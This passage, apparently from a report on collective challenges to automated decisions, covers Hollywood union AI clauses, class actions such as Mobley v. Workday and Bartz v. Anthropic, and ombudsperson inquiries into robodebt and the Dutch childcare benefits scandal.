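The Guild's summary extends the notice to licences for "the produced projects based on those scripts", meaning finished films and series. The memorandum mentions only literary material, and the summary states that the memorandum prevails where the two differ. A developer training a video generator would want the films more than the scripts, so under the memorandum's wording the Guild might not be notified of some of the most valuable licences.

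Some observers thought the Guild should have won more, a complaint The Ankler made in the title of *The WGA Had Three Years to Think About AI. They Didn’t*. *The WGA Deal’s ‘Cruelest Cut’* (Low, 2026) quotes the writer Marc Guggenheim on the Guild's position: "They had us over all the barrels". The Guild needed hundreds of millions of dollars for health care, so it had less to trade for AI clauses, and it will not normally be able to bargain over them again until 2030.

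### Actors and directors

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had a more visible threat to bargain over. In 2025 a production company introduced Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Under the union's contract, such a figure is a "synthetic" if it looks like a real performer but is not recognisable as any particular one, is not voiced by a person, and fills a role for which the producer has hired nobody. Since 2023, producers who want to use one have had to notify the union and bargain.

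Before the 2026 talks, many people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would require producers who used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this a nonstarter because the studios had not yet used synthetic performers. The union instead accepted a rule described in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers declare that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also show that it adds such value compared with a digital replica of a real performer, which is subject to rules on consent and pay. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an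 actor's fee for the role.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". RedShark News (2026) reports that critics inside the union consider the phrase too vague to hold up. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, sees some advantage in the uncertainty. He told TheWrap that a producer would have to allow about a month for the process in the shooting schedule, and that nobody could be sure how an arbitrator would rule. His argument is plausible when the role is an ordinary one that an actor could fill next week, but less so when a studio wants an arbitrator to settle the question in its favour.

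Members approved the contract with 91.42 per cent of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Turnout was about 19 per cent, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). The contract also has a notice clause on training licences that closely matches the writers' clause but applies to recorded performances.

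The actors can challenge the use of a synthetic performer before filming begins and demand reasons for it. The writers have no comparable right over an AI draft, but the studio must pay and credit them as if the draft did not exist. The actors' clause should also be easier to enforce, because a synthetic performer has to appear on screen, while a human rewrite can hide the use of an AI draft.

The directors' 2026 contract gives them control over AI-generated footage and sets up an employer-funded training programme, according to their guild, the DGA (2026). The Miami Herald reports that studios must also notify the guild when they license directors' work to train generative AI.

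### Enforcement and the limits of the contract

No grievance or arbitration under Article 72 seems to have become public by early December 2026. Studios and unions often settle grievances privately, so there may have been some that went unreported. In 2025, Written By, the western Guild's magazine, reported that the union had met separately with every major studio and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with such material.

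This silence could mean that the clauses work, or that studios are using AI drafts and concealing them. A studio gains little from an AI draft if it has to pay the next writer in full, and it may also worry about copyright. But the Guild relies on what companies tell it and what members notice, and the members with the most to report may not know they were given an AI draft. POLITICO's journalists, by contrast, could see the errors in AI summaries on their own homepage.

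The clauses also regulate only a narrow part of what AI does. They bind the studios that signed the contract, as deployers of AI, and mostly settle who gets paid and credited. If a chatbot fills a script with stereotypes or reproduces a scene from someone else's film, Article 72 does not require anyone to fix it. The chatbot's developer has not signed the contract unless it owns a studio. A writer's report to the Guild can lead to a claim for a higher fee, but it may not reach the engineers who could change the model.

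The Guild therefore pursues developers by other means. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios, urging them to act against the use of its members' scripts for training because the studios usually own the copyright. In October 2026 both branches filed court briefs backing *The New York Times* in its copyright dispute with Microsoft and OpenAI. Authors have brought similar disputes as class actions. *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the eastern branch now also gives members free access to Cloak, a program that aims to make scripts illegible to most AI models but readable to people.

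### Would the clauses work in other trades?

The rule on AI drafts is attractive for other unions because they would not need to audit a model or prove that it makes mistakes. An employer that has to pay for the whole task even when AI did the first part has much less reason to use AI to cut fees. Translation agencies, for example, often pay translators less to correct a machine's version than to translate a text themselves. A union contract modelled on Article 72 would require the full translation fee for both.

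The approach shows some signs of spreading. The actors and directors obtained similar notice of training licences within three months of the writers' deal. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* reports strong AI protections in several of the union's contracts with online media companies. Carpenter quotes the sociologist Jake Rosenfeld on research suggesting that successful strikes can be "contagious", and Schurman thought the writers' victory would "probably" influence other unions. The law firm Jackson Lewis, which advises employers, expects them to face more such demands, and its *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes AI as an established bargaining issue in the industry.

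All of this evidence comes from entertainment and the media, where the unions deal with many of the same companies and learn from one another. The Hollywood writers could stop much of American film and television production at once, a power few workers have. They were on strike for 148 days, joined by the actors for about the last two months. McClatchy's journalists, by contrast, had to bargain newsroom by newsroom, and most American workers have no union.

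Article 72 also builds on decades of earlier bargaining. The contract already had a minimum fee for each kind of script, a definition of a writer, and a procedure for deciding credits. The Guild could protect all three by declaring that AI output did not count. Staff in the call centre earn an hourly wage and receive no credit for a conversation, so if a chatbot handles the first half of every call, a union has no separate fee for that half to insist on.

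A guaranteed fee does not protect jobs, because studios could use AI to do the same work with fewer writers, each paid in full. The Hollywood writers have some protection against this because their 2023 contract also set minimum staff numbers. According to Carpenter, a series of 13 or more episodes needs at least six writers once it is approved for production. A translators' union that copied only the AI clauses would not have this protection. Its members would earn the full fee for each text, but an agency could still give all the work to half as many of them.

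## Class actions: one lawsuit for many decisions

The 32 older applicants in the opening example have no union and no contract clause about AI. If they live in the United States, they may still be able to sue together, and one lawsuit can settle a question that affects thousands of rejected applicants.

### What makes a group a class

Before a class action can go ahead, a judge has to certify the class, which means deciding that the group can sue as one. In US federal courts, Rule 23 requires the named plaintiffs to show that the group is too large for an ordinary joint lawsuit, that its members share a question of law or fact, that their own claims are typical, and that they and their lawyers will represent the others adequately. If they seek money for the whole class, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. The result of such a case usually binds every member who has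 not opted out.

Most disputes over certification concern the shared question, or commonality. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, so the reason one woman missed a promotion revealed little about why another did. The Court contrasted this with an employer that gives every applicant the same biased test. Those applicants could sue as a class because whether the test is biased has the same answer for all of them. Hiring software can resemble the test or the managers, depending on how it works and how employers use it.

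Class actions can get around Olson's free-rider problem, since a lawyer can pay the costs up front in return for a share of the winnings. But this works only for large groups. If a challenge costs €1,600 and wins each applicant €100 in compensation, a lawyer who takes a third needs 48 applicants to break even.

Group claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, proceed as opt-in collectives, lawsuits that cover only people who choose to join. The Act borrows this procedure from a wage law. A judge may allow notices to go out to potential members based on little more than plausible allegations that they are "similarly situated". Once both sides have gathered evidence, the judge reconsiders whether they are and can break up the collective. Even if 100,000 people are eligible, a collective starts with a handful of plaintiffs and grows only as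 others hear about it and sign a form, whereas a class action would include all of them from the start and lose only a few.

### Calculating a disparity

American law forbids employers to reject people because they are old. It also forbids some practices that apply the same rules to everyone but disproportionately exclude members of a protected group, which is called disparate impact. Plaintiffs who allege disparate impact do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which helps them when software contributed to the decision.

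In the opening example, the selection rates were 50 per cent for the younger applicants and 20 per cent for the older ones. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.4. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests a disparate impact. The guidelines cover race and sex, among other things, but not age, though the arithmetic is the same. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap at least this wide would appear about once in 200 tries.

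The two tests can disagree when the numbers are very large. With a million applicants in each group, a difference between 50 and 49.5 per cent would be far too big to put down to chance, yet the ratio would be 0.99. Few people would call that a serious disparity, though it would mean that recruiters looked at 5,000 fewer older applicants.

Even if the plaintiff proves a disparity, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article in the University of Miami's law review. The plaintiff can then answer by identifying an equally useful practice with less impact that the employer refused to adopt. In age cases the employer has an easier defence, because it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

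This calculation requires data on who applied, how old they were and what the software did with each application. Rejected applicants don't have this data. Their best chance of getting it is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Discovery may be their only way to get it when a private company runs the software for private employers.

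### Mobley v. Workday

Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to recruit and manage staff. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 of his applications to employers using its software had failed. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

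The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At those average odds, an applicant would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But among a million people who each applied 100 times, nearly 400 would get no offers by chance, and some candidates have much worse odds than others. Mobley's record gave him reason to suspect the software, but testing that suspicion requires comparing many applicants.

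Mobley sued Workday, which developed the software, but none of the employers that used it. Discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not hiring for any of these jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If the allegations were true, employers had let Workday's software reject unsuitable candidates, which is a traditional part of hiring. Lin did not let the plaintiffs claim that Workday had intended to discriminate.

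*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains the limit Lin set on the agent theory. If an employer sorted applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removed everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday could therefore be liable for what its own AI contributes, but not for criteria that an employer chose. Without the agent theory, applicants would have to sue hundreds of employers one by one, and each case would contain only part of the pattern.

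### One policy or thousands?

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025), Judge Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a single policy that had allegedly made everyone in the proposed collective compete "on unequal footing." Workday objected that employers choose whether to switch the AI features on, and that a tool trained on each employer's existing staff would affect applicants differently at each company. Lin answered that the collective included only people whose applications had gone through the AI features. On the differences between employers, Lin cited a case in which evidence that some Costco regions had no gap between men and women did not defeat a nationwide claim.

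The ruling was preliminary, and Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard a "low bar". Workday may still show that its system does not work in a unified way. Its objection is worth taking seriously because combining results from different employers can suggest severe discrimination that none of them practised. Suppose one employer passes half of all applicants and another passes a tenth, both regardless of age. The first receives 90 younger applicants and 10 older ones, and the second receives 10 younger and 90 older. Together they pass 46 of the 100 younger applicants but only 14 of the 100 older ones.

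Statisticians can avoid this error by comparing older and younger applicants for the same job and then combining the results. So the variety of employers does not rule out a joint case, but the plaintiffs need data from each employer to make it properly.

Whether the plaintiffs can point to one common policy also depends on how the tools work. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. If the same model does this for every customer, it is much like the common test in *Dukes*. The plaintiffs allege that another tool learns from an employer's existing workforce, so the same code might favour older applicants at one company and younger ones at another. That would look like thousands of policies, although the plaintiffs could reply that copying the existing workforce is itself the common policy. Workday told the court that this tool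 only connects employers to other companies' AI.

### From hundreds of millions to 15,000

Workday warned that notices might invite "hundreds of millions" of people to join the lawsuit. Judge Lin rejected this objection, saying that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to withhold notice. In the end, few people joined.

The same court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) shows that joining took several steps. Applicants first had to list, in an online form, the employers they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An outside administrator compared each form with a list of employers that had used the AI features. Applicants who passed this check could then file a consent to join, knowing that the employers would learn their names and that they might still turn out to be ineligible. Someone looking for work may well hesitate to let those employers know that they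 have joined a lawsuit about hiring.

The plaintiffs had to pay for the publicity, which ran on social media and not on Workday's platform. The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 people joined. No one knows how many could have, but if ten million people were eligible, about 0.15 per cent joined. Under an opt-out rule, the rest would have been included automatically.

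### The missing data

In May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold data from its software bias tests from the plaintiffs in discovery. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. For this reason, their firm, Duane Morris, advises companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. Workday can still talk publicly about its tests without showing the plaintiffs the results. A spokesperson told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the company rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups".

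Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. A year earlier, while considering how to notify people, Lin had thought Workday could probably reach these records because its contracts make an exception for court orders. Beeler held that the exception did not give Workday control of the data. According to Strydom, the court found in July 2026 that Workday did not possess the data either, because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open. The plaintiffs could still subpoena the employers, but some responded by telling them to ask Workday.

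The plaintiffs won access to reports on Workday's own workforce because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. Employers file such reports mainly to show the race and sex of their staff, so the reports are unlikely to help with the age claim.

### The June ruling and the retreat from disparate impact

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the plaintiffs to sue under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act as well as federal law. Workday had argued that the Act should not cover applicants in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin found it enough that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under the Act, an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove each employer liable. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's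 new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

The state claims matter more because the federal government is turning against disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces discrimination law at work, had backed Mobley earlier in the case. On 9 June 2026 the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's rules on testing job applicants were unlawful. In its view, plaintiffs must show that the practice itself caused the disparity and offer specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. The opinion concerns Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion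 lacks the force of law, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that it leaves private lawsuits and state law in place. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC has also proposed to rescind parts of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026.

Workday argues that federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed. Lin disagreed and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July to let Workday appeal that point before the case ends. A later appeal could defeat the age claim without any court examining what the software does.

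### Workday's November filings

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action over alleged discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings. One opposes the class, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

Workday opposes the class, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It argues that because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Workday is repeating its "thousands of policies" argument, which the court must now assess under the stricter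 test for a class.

Workday opposes the collective, saying there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or no response, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

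The missing age data is a serious problem because the claim is entirely about age. The gap is partly due to the rulings that made Workday's tests and its customers' records unavailable. Lin had also suggested in 2025, when discussing whom to notify, that graduation dates could stand in for age.

The comparison between employers undermines any argument that a rejection proves the AI was involved, but it is weaker than it sounds. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected or ignored them, so they would report rejection and silence from almost any employer. A list of the plaintiffs' rejections doesn't show whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones where the features were on, which is the question that matters. All of these points are Workday's arguments, and no court has found that its tools discriminate or that they do not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March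 2027.

### Patients, tenants and authors

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a class action over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families who sued in Minnesota in November 2023 alleged that the insurer used these estimates to stop paying for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. They also alleged that patients won about nine in ten appeals, but only 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If so, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 refusals might include thousands of mistakes, though people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says the program guides care and does not make coverage decisions.

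In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the claims for breach of contract proceed because the insurer had said in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling awarded no money and ordered no change to the program. Even if the plaintiffs finally win on those claims, they might be compensated for the breach without anyone deciding whether the estimates are accurate.

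The case against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, did change a system. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat. She had a housing voucher that would cover much of the rent and a good reference from her landlord of many years, but her SafeRent score was too low. When she appealed, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. Louis and another tenant sued in 2022, alleging that the score gave weight to credit history but none to the vouchers, and so had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.

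SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and a judge gave final approval in November 2024. For five years, it must generally leave its score off reports on applicants with vouchers. If it develops a new score for these applicants, an outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it first. The settlement therefore paid people and also changed the reports on future applicants who had never heard of the case. No court decided whether the old score was discriminatory, and applicants without vouchers did not benefit from the change.

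By far the largest sum comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Alsup then certified a class of copyright owners. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement, which Alsup preliminarily approved that September, did not require Anthropic to retrain or withdraw any model.

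*Bartz* is a collective challenge to an AI developer's conduct rather than an AI decision. The unlawful act was downloading the books, which people at Anthropic had decided to do. The authors would have had the same claim if Anthropic had never trained a model. Claude had not judged, ranked or refused anybody. The case would have come closer to contesting the system itself if the authors had demanded that Anthropic remove their books from its models.

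### Waivers, cost and delay

Many people have given up the right to join a class action, often without noticing. Companies put clauses in their terms of service and employment contracts that require people to take disputes to private arbitration individually. The Supreme Court upheld such waivers for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). Companies write these clauses to prevent group claims, unlike the arbitration that POLITICO's journalists used to enforce their union contract.

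A waiver works only if the company can show that the person agreed to it. Bot Mutiny reports that a judge let a class action against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, stay in court because the company's sign-up page did not display the terms conspicuously enough. Rejected applicants often have no contract with the software's developer, although an employer can put an arbitration clause in the application form.

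Lawyers have also used arbitration clauses to put pressure on the companies that wrote them, by filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 Judge Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with more than 5,000 couriers, which exposed it to about $9.5 million in fees. Such pressure can lead to a settlement, but it is less likely to produce a public finding about how a system treats people, because each arbitrator hears one claim in private.

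Class actions are expensive, and the lawyers who pay for them may not have enough money or give the case enough attention. In January 2026, two days before the plaintiffs' certification motion was due, Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers could represent the group. The court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) cites evidence "strongly suggesting" that they had been "asleep at the wheel". Workday had given them a customer list in October, but they had not subpoenaed any of those customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026), the lawyers disputed the criticism and said they were talking to others, including the foundation of the retirees' group AARP, about joining the case.

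Lawyers may also want to settle before their clients would, though a judge must approve any class settlement and members can object to it. About $1.1 million of the $2.3 million SafeRent settlement went on lawyers' fees and costs, nearly as much as went to the tenants. The lawyers also won a change to the system, whose value that total does not include. But lawyers paid a percentage of the money earn nothing extra for a better algorithm, so they have more incentive to seek cash.

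Delay is a harder objection to answer. *Mobley* will be more than four years old by the March 2027 hearing, and the court will still be deciding who may sue. Workday acquired two of the three disputed features only in 2024, after the case had begun. By the time a court rules on the software, employers may no longer use it.

### Representative actions in the European Union

The EU has tried to avoid some of these problems by letting organisations sue on consumers' behalf. Under the Representative Actions Directive (Directive (EU) 2020/1828), which member states have had to apply since June 2023, consumer associations and public bodies can qualify to ask a court to stop a practice, award redress, or both. To have a practice stopped, they do not need to sign up individual consumers or prove that anyone lost money. This suits challenges to faulty algorithms, where each person's loss may be small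 or hard to show.

The directive applies only to breaches of the EU laws it lists, which include the GDPR and now the AI Act. When a case seeks money, each country may choose an opt-in or an opt-out system for its own residents, but people living abroad must opt in. The loser generally pays the winner's costs, which deters weak cases but also associations with small budgets. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, but national rules on this are usually narrower than American discovery. A European association might therefore find it easier to start a case like *Mobley* but harder to get the selection rates.

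It probably could not bring that case under the directive anyway, because the directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A job applicant is unlikely to qualify, though a tenant or an insurance customer would. Article 80 of the GDPR offers job applicants a narrower route. They can authorise a non-profit organisation to bring their data protection claims, and member states may let such organisations act without authorisation, though not to claim compensation.

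## Ombudspersons and public complaint bodies

An ombudsperson is an independent official who investigates complaints against an institution. A letter from one person can start an investigation, whereas a class action needs a suitable legal claim and a lawyer willing to fund it. Complaining is free, and the complainant does not have to show that anyone broke the law, because an ombudsperson can also criticise conduct that is lawful but unreasonable. Most ombudspersons deal only with public bodies, so they can help a benefit claimant but seldom a rejected job applicant.

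### From one complaint to an investigation

Suppose a welfare agency's software stops a claimant's payment and the agency's help desk cannot say why. The claimant can complain to an ombudsperson, who, unlike the help desk, does not answer to the agency's managers. The ombudsperson's staff can ask for the claimant's file, the agency's correspondence and the rules the software applied. If they find a mistake, they ask the agency to correct it, and the matter often ends there.

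When several claimants report the same problem, many ombudspersons can investigate the whole programme on their own initiative and publish a report with recommendations. The agency may reject them, but it then has to defend itself to parliament and the press. A court can order the agency to act, but it rules on the claims the parties bring and may never look at the rest of the programme. Unlike an ombudsperson, a regulator can usually impose fines.

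The office of Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated robodebt, a new online system at the country's welfare service, Centrelink, after people began complaining in late 2016 about debts the system had raised. The office gave the complaints their own label in its records and counted 241 in three months. It examined individual cases, met legal advice services and questioned the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), by acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn, used several of the complaints as case studies.

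### How robodebt produced debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the department had compared the incomes people declared with tax records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious and could ask employers for payslips. From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week and left people to explain the discrepancies online. If someone did not reply, or simply confirmed the tax office's figure, the system spread that income evenly over the period the employer had reported.

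Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She truthfully declares no income, so she is entitled to the full benefit and owes nothing. But if her employer's record covers the whole year, the system divides A$26,000 by 26 and attributes A$1,000 of income to every fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 thirteen times, or A$5,850. A 10 per cent "recovery fee" could bring the bill to A$6,435, almost all the benefit she received.

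Much the same happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there all year, and Centrelink demanded A$5,874.53. Her former employer had changed hands several times and she could not get payslips. The debt eventually fell to zero. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, according to the overview of the later Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

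### Why winning at the tribunal changed nothing

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those individual cases and kept using averages rather than appealing to the tribunal's higher level, which might have settled the question for everyone. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people who appealed later usually could not know that others had won.

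### What the Ombudsman found and missed

Glenn's report led to improvements. The department's first letters left out the phone number of the team that could help and did not warn people that confirming a correct annual income could create a false debt. Glenn also thought it unfair to expect people to find payslips from several years earlier. The department accepted all eight of his recommendations, and in a follow-up report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" in carrying them out.

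But Glenn also called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to [the department]". The system could calculate a debt correctly from complete payslips, but it averaged income when it didn't have them. When Glenn asked, the department had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. Nobody could say how accurate the debts were until it tested a large sample, as he suggested.

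The report did not question whether averaging was legal. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials at first gave the Ombudsman only a newer opinion that supported averaging. When his office pressed for the earlier advice, they provided it but falsely said that the scheme had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one of these officials, Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer her to prosecutors because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

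The deception only partly explains the omission. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn told the Royal Commission he had doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal. A draft of his report had raised the issue, but the final version did not. His office could also have issued formal notices, which carried penalties for withholding documents. A report by the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee cites the Royal Commission's finding that the office only made requests, apparently assuming that public servants would answer them honestly.

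Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism. The 241 complaints had alerted the Ombudsman to a faulty system, but his report helped keep it running for another two and a half years.

### The test case, the class action and the bill

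Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt. The department recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defend the method and risk losing. It had also recalculated after the tribunal's decisions, but this time it agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount.

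The government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and accepted a court declaration in her favour. Shortly before, on 19 November 2019, the minister had announced that the department would stop raising debts from averages alone. Lawyers filed the class action the same day. The two individual cases therefore did most to end averaging, while the class action helped people get their money back. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the class action, and the government then announced refunds. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off other people's unpaid debts.

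The class action settled that November. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and compensation came to A$112 million. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Some victims' grievances went beyond money. Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. She told the news agency AAP that the lack of consequences for those responsible was "grossly disappointing but not surprising", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

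Robodebt used a simple automated rule that was not learned from data, and many people would not call it AI. It is still relevant to AI because the department took its staff out of most decisions and made people disprove the results, and an agency could do the same with a more sophisticated model. Robodebt's error was unusually easy to understand. Once the shop assistant knew about the averaging, she could find the mistake with a calculator. She would have no comparable way to check a model that weighs hundreds of factors.

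### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the ombudsperson identified an injustice early, but the government was slow to correct it. The tax authority pays Dutch parents childcare benefit in advance. If parents could not prove they had paid their own share of the costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

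In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published a report on 232 families who had lost their benefit because the authority suspected a childminding agency of fraud. He found that the authority had treated them too harshly and recommended that it compensate them. The Netherlands' highest administrative court supported the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month, almost three and a half years after the Ombudsman's report. By then it was clear that the scandal involved tens of thousands of parents.

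The authority also used a risk model, which learned from past applications and selected new ones for staff to check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. Van Zutphen's report had not examined the model. The 232 families could describe how officials had treated them, but parents whom the model selected could not have known that their nationality had raised their score.

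### Automated decisions in 2025 and 2026

Australia's Ombudsman has since been more willing to call an automated system unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concerns the rules that penalise unemployed people for missing appointments or failing to apply for jobs. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of people who repeatedly broke the rules without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", so that officials would also consider whether the penalty was appropriate. But nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically when an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse.

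This affected 964 people before the employment department paused the cancellations in July 2024. The department's policy staff had assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the legal change. Quality checks did not catch the error. Parliament had also required the head of the department to establish safeguards for people using digital services, but more than three years later they still did not exist.

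ACOSS (2025), the main umbrella group for Australian welfare charities, described the investigation as a response to its complaint. The Ombudsman said the department had reported the problem two days before ACOSS raised its concerns, so the complaint added pressure but did not uncover the fault. People whose payments stopped could hardly have uncovered it, because they would have had to know that an official was now supposed to consider their circumstances and had not done so.

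A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined what the department did for the 964 people. By December 2025 it had paid 604 of them about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,450 each. The Ombudsman found the process unfair because people seeking more had to find old records to prove the effects of the department's mistake. Indigenous Australians made up 46 per cent of those affected but 16 per cent of people using the employment service.

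The Point (2026) reports that the government responded with A$44 million, largely to put human decision-makers into the process, and that welfare advocates criticised the response. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promised that reductions and cancellations would stay paused until it could show the process was lawful.

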